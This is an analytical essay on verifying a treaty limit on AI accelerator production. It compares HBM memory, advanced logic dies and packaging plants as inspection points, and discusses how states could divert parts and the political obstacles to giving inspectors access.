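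Inspectors would care more about the number of plants. The three big HBM makers operate at seven or more locations in South Korea, Taiwan and Japan. Only two or three plants run the TSMC process behind most accelerators, according to an estimate in the notes to the draft treaty, though Nvidia has since moved to a newer process. Logic chips would mean fewer plants to inspect, but the difference is small compared with the hundreds of facilities that nuclear inspectors already cover.

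Small producers could complicate verification more than a few extra plants would. Grunewald and Akula, in AI Frontiers, attribute 97% of HBM wafer production to the three big companies. If total output were 80 million stacks a year, the other 3% would be 2.4 million stacks at equal yields, enough for 300,000 accelerators. Inspectors would also need access to CXMT in China, just as a count of logic dies would have to include SMIC.

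### Which part goes mostly into AI

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took over 90% of the world's HBM by value in 2025 but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Some of the remaining HBM goes into scientific supercomputers, but those can usually train AI models too. An inspector would therefore have reason to worry about nearly every missing stack of HBM, whereas a missing logic wafer might have been meant for phones.

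For every wafer of accelerator dies, a logic plant processes on average about seven wafers of other products. If it mislabelled 1% of those other wafers, it could make about 7% more accelerator dies without declaring them. In a year with 10 million accelerators, the undeclared dies would be enough for more than 700,000 extra ones.

Inspectors could probably tell an accelerator from a phone chip easily, as the notes to the draft treaty claim, because an accelerator's dies are several times as large. But PC and networking chips also use advanced logic, and some of their dies are large too. To rule out mislabelling, inspectors would have to examine the products of many companies that have nothing to do with AI training and whose designs are trade secrets.

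HBM has a similar problem at the start of its production, because its wafers come from DRAM lines that also make memory for phones and PCs, and makers move capacity between the two when prices change. In June 2026, TrendForce's *Memory Giants Split on HBM4 Strategy* (2026) reported that SK Hynix was slowing its move into HBM4 to make more ordinary DRAM. TrendForce cut its forecast of the company's HBM4 shipments that year from 4.5 billion gigabits to 4 billion. The difference is 62.5 million GB, enough for about 217,000 Rubins. Delays in customer approval also contributed to the cut, so not all of it reflects a free choice to switch.

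This year, memory makers have had a commercial incentive to shift production away from HBM. Micron's chief executive said in March that the company's other products had higher margins, according to TrendForce. In July, *Samsung, SK Hynix prioritize DDR5 as margins near HBM levels* (Wang, 2026) reported that the two Korean companies were giving their flexible capacity to ordinary memory while keeping the HBM volumes they had promised customers. A government could order its companies to switch capacity to HBM regardless of prices.

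Most of the world's DRAM lines belong to companies that inspectors would already be visiting. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron together had 87% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, based on the shares 박 reports. Taiwan's Nanya had about 2% and Winbond less than 1%, and both have grown by selling older types of DRAM that the big three are abandoning. The largest other producer is CXMT.

An inspector would therefore learn little about HBM from counting all DRAM wafers, so the count has to start at the via-making machines or the stacking plants. 권 reports that when SK Hynix decided in November to expand HBM4 production further, it put most of the money into packaging and testing and was discussing orders for machines that bond, cut and inspect the memory. Inspectors would still need to monitor a line that has via-making machines but currently makes ordinary DRAM, because its operator could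 switch it back to HBM.

HBM production is still clearly easier to single out than accelerator die production. An inspector can ignore most of a DRAM factory by starting where the through-silicon vias are made, but in a logic plant the machines that make accelerator dies also make the plant's other chips.

### Making each part in secret

The most advanced logic chips need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints finer circuits than older lithography can. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, so its delivery and service records would reveal nearly every plant able to make dies like Rubin's. HBM has no comparable bottleneck. Grunewald and Akula describe older immersion lithography as crucial to much of HBM's development, and CXMT makes its HBM with stockpiled ASML immersion machines and with equipment from Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron.

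EUV isn't essential for every AI chip either, since SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend dies with older machines. EUV's value as a point of control therefore depends on how much performance a state would lose by using an older process.

Slower memory would reduce pretraining speed by a fairly small amount. An H100 with HBM half as fast would need about 590 operations per byte to reach its peak speed, and the main calculations in Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B did about 1,500 per byte. Reinforcement learning would slow down much more, because generating text depends on memory bandwidth.

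Older logic is a bigger handicap. Training Llama 3.1 405B in 60 days would take about 58,600 accelerators as fast as the A100 of 2020, compared with about 4,570 Rubins. At 800 watts each, twice the A100's rated power, the older accelerators would draw about 47 MW, while the Rubins would draw about 11 MW. A state that could make only older logic would therefore need a much larger site, which would be easier to find by satellite.

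Koopmanschap and Barten expect secret chip factories to become possible if dangerous training runs come to need less computing power. They think such a factory would still be larger and easier to detect than the data centre it supplied, and they also recommend tracking chipmaking equipment. Their argument about detection is more convincing for a new logic plant than for an HBM line hidden inside a DRAM factory.

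Inside a declared factory, though, logic may be easier to divert than memory. A plant that already makes advanced phone processors needs only a new set of masks, the stencils for the circuits, to make accelerator dies. If a wafer has room for about 60 Rubin dies, the 5,200 dies in 2,600 Rubins would take about 90 wafers before losses. Their memory would take about 500 wafers and extra machines. Tracking equipment is therefore a strong check on secret logic plants but a weak one on secret logic production in declared plants.

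### Doing without one of the parts

Developers can train with less HBM by recomputing activations or keeping part of the training state in server memory. Inspectors who knew how many stacks were missing therefore couldn't tell how many accelerators a state might build. A hidden store of 80,000 stacks would equip 10,000 Rubins with the usual eight stacks each, or 20,000 with four.

The four-stack version would have 144 GB of memory and 9.6 TB/s of bandwidth. It would need about 420 operations per byte to reach its peak speed, again well below the number in Llama's main calculations. For pretraining on a large cluster, halving the memory on each chip could nearly double the computing power from the same hidden stacks, as long as the state had enough logic dies.

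A state can't make the same trade with logic dies. With 20,000 of Rubin's dies, it can build at most 10,000 Rubins, whatever it does about memory. Limiting logic dies therefore limits computing power more tightly than limiting HBM does.

AI training always needs logic chips, but many slow chips can replace a few fast ones. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) list older chips and local manufacture as ways to evade monitoring that relies on customs records. Gaming cards are another possible substitute. All of these options require more chips and more electricity for the same training run.

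### Following the parts before and after packaging

Rubin has two logic dies and eight HBM stacks, so inspectors would have a quarter as many items to count if they counted logic dies instead of stacks. TSMC makes the logic dies for most accelerators and packages most of those dies, so they often stay with one company until they are part of an accelerator. This leaves fewer opportunities for theft, but inspectors would often have no second company's delivery records to compare with TSMC's.

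HBM usually passes from a memory maker to a packaging company, often across a border. Both companies record the delivery, and customs officials may record it too, as in the South Korean export statistics that Bernstein used.

Those statistics can show large changes quickly. 권 reports that Bernstein found total HBM exports rose 45% from August to September 2026, while exports from SK Hynix's provinces nearly doubled. The statistics are much less useful for counting stacks. Samsung's exports were worth about four times as much per kilogram as SK Hynix's, a gap far larger than the difference in their prices. An inspector couldn't convert kilograms into stacks without knowing what else affected the weight.

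Wasil and colleagues suggest that governments use customs data to look for unexpected flows of critical hardware. This would help track HBM stacks shipped from South Korea to Taiwan or Malaysia, but it would miss a Chinese accelerator that uses memory from CXMT and logic from SMIC, because neither part needs to cross a border.

After packaging, the two parts move as one product, so neither has much of an advantage.

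### Whose factories the inspectors would visit

These comparisons matter only if governments allow access. Scher and Thiergart expect monitoring to be politically difficult because of the access it requires, and easier if fewer governments have to take part. Wasil and colleagues think a country's willingness would depend on international distrust and on how seriously it took the risks of AI. Koopmanschap and Barten don't analyze sovereignty or commercial objections. So there is little evidence about whether South Korea, Taiwan, the United States or China would admit inspectors to its chip factories.

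Monitoring HBM would place most of the burden on South Korea, whose two makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, had 83% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026. President Lee Jae-myung wants to double the country's memory capacity by 2030, according to TechNews' *實際產能僅計畫 1/6？* (2026). A limit on accelerator production would work against that goal. Inspections alone might be more acceptable to South Korea, particularly if they allowed Korean companies to sell HBM to monitored Chinese sites, but Samsung and SK Hynix would want to keep their yields secret from competitors.

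Monitoring logic chips would depend mainly on Taiwan. China claims the island and objects to treating it as a state, so Taiwan probably couldn't join a treaty as an ordinary member. The International Atomic Energy Agency provides a precedent for a workaround. It inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities, even though Taiwan isn't a member, under an arrangement that includes the United States. TSMC might still worry that inspectors from rival countries would learn its manufacturing methods.

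Using HBM rather than logic chips as the point of control would still involve Taiwan. Micron does most of its stacking there, TSMC makes the base dies for SK Hynix's HBM4, and most stacks go to Taiwan for packaging.

The United States has influence over both supply chains because the factories use American machines. It might prefer to keep that influence rather than share control with an international body. Its companies would also bear most of the cost of any limit on production. China would have to open CXMT and SMIC to inspectors, which would reveal how far each lags behind foreign competitors. China might accept this in return for legal access to foreign chips or inspections of American companies, but it would have little reason to accept checks on its factories alone.

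*The Closing Window* argues that governments should try to keep the supply chain concentrated, because inspectors can track new chips more easily when they come from a few places. At a minimum, it recommends letting chipmaking equipment spread only to places likely to accept future verification. SK Hynix's planned stacking plant in Indiana would fit that rule if the United States joined an agreement, though it would add another site to inspect.

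### Checking one part against the other

An accelerator needs both HBM and logic, so

accelerators ≤ the smaller of (stacks ÷ stacks per accelerator) and (logic dies ÷ dies per accelerator).

Controlling either HBM or logic chips would limit accelerator output only if inspectors know about every source of the part, including stockpiles, and the number used in each accelerator is fixed. A designer can double the number of accelerators made from the same HBM by halving the stacks in each one, so controlling logic chips sets a firmer limit.

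The formula also suggests that inspectors with records for both memory stacks and logic dies could catch false figures. If a memory maker hid 800,000 good stacks by reporting them as failures, manufacturers could finish 100,000 fewer accelerators, since each needs eight stacks. At two logic dies per accelerator, that would leave 200,000 dies unused, and inspectors would see more dies than the reported memory could match.

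However, they might not recognise the surplus as cheating. In the example year, with 10 million accelerators, a one-percentage-point error in the yield of either part equals about 147,000 accelerators, which is more than the discrepancy they would be looking for. The check would therefore still depend on careful scrap records.

A state that wanted working accelerators would need logic dies as well as memory. If it diverted 800,000 stacks and 200,000 dies together, the remaining parts would still match, so comparing memory with logic is weakest against the diversion most useful to a cheater. The main benefit of the comparison is that a cheater must falsify two sets of records, which is hard when the memory comes from SK Hynix in South Korea and the logic from TSMC in Taiwan.

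The two sets aren't always independent. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), Samsung makes advanced logic chips and also produces memory on a large scale, so one company could provide both parts of an accelerator. The Chinese government has authority over the country's memory maker, logic maker and packaging company. Cross-checking would therefore work best for the suppliers of American chip designers and worst against a government that had decided to cheat using its own industry.

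Inspectors would also need to know the design of each accelerator. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* notes that two accelerators can require very different amounts of HBM, packaging and logic. A Rubin uses eight stacks of HBM, while an AMD MI455X uses twelve. A company that reported 100,000 Rubins as MI455Xs could therefore hide 400,000 stacks, enough for 50,000 more Rubins. An inspector who looked at the packages would notice the difference immediately.

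### Packaging plants as a third option

A packaging plant receives logic chips and HBM stacks and sends out accelerators, so inspectors there could count all three and see how many stacks each design uses. They could do most of this at TSMC. DIGITIMES's *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026) forecasts that manufacturers will ship 26 million high-end AI accelerators for data centres in 2027, and that TSMC will package 85.8% of them. The other 3.7 million would be far too many to leave uncounted.

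CoWoS has also been about as specific to AI as HBM, with the same four designers taking more than 90% of capacity by value in 2025, but it is starting to become less so. Wallstreetcn's *谁在抢CoWoS？* cites Morgan Stanley's forecast that demand will rise from 1.38 million wafers in 2026 to 2.68 million in 2027. More than 100,000 of Nvidia's wafers would go to Vera, a conventional processor, and Nvidia also uses CoWoS for network switch chips.

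Similar packaging is spreading to other companies. TSMC's lines are full and it prioritizes accelerators, so designers of server processors are taking orders to ASE, SPIL and Amkor, according to DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026). Intel and Samsung have rival methods, and China's JCET is trying to catch up. TSMC's lead should still last a few more years. TrendForce expects the current version of CoWoS to remain the main choice for AI chips until 2028, with Intel picking up some of the orders TSMC can't handle, according to 蘇's *台積CoWoS-L產能吃緊 Intel EMIB-T能否搶走AI封裝訂單？* (2026).

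As other products adopt this kind of packaging, inspectors could use HBM to decide which packages to count, since most server processors and switch chips don't contain any. A package with several HBM stacks would need a serial number and a declared destination. A package without HBM would need further inspection only if its logic was fast enough for AI training, as with Nvidia's Groq 3.

Packaging is probably the easiest of the three steps to reproduce in secret. Joining finished parts doesn't require EUV machines, and China already has a large assembly and testing industry. A state that had diverted both HBM stacks and logic dies might package them at an undeclared plant, perhaps with a higher failure rate than TSMC's. Inspectors at TSMC's packaging lines wouldn't see those accelerators. They would need production records from the memory factories and logic plants, and a reliable count of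 the scrap, to notice that parts were missing.
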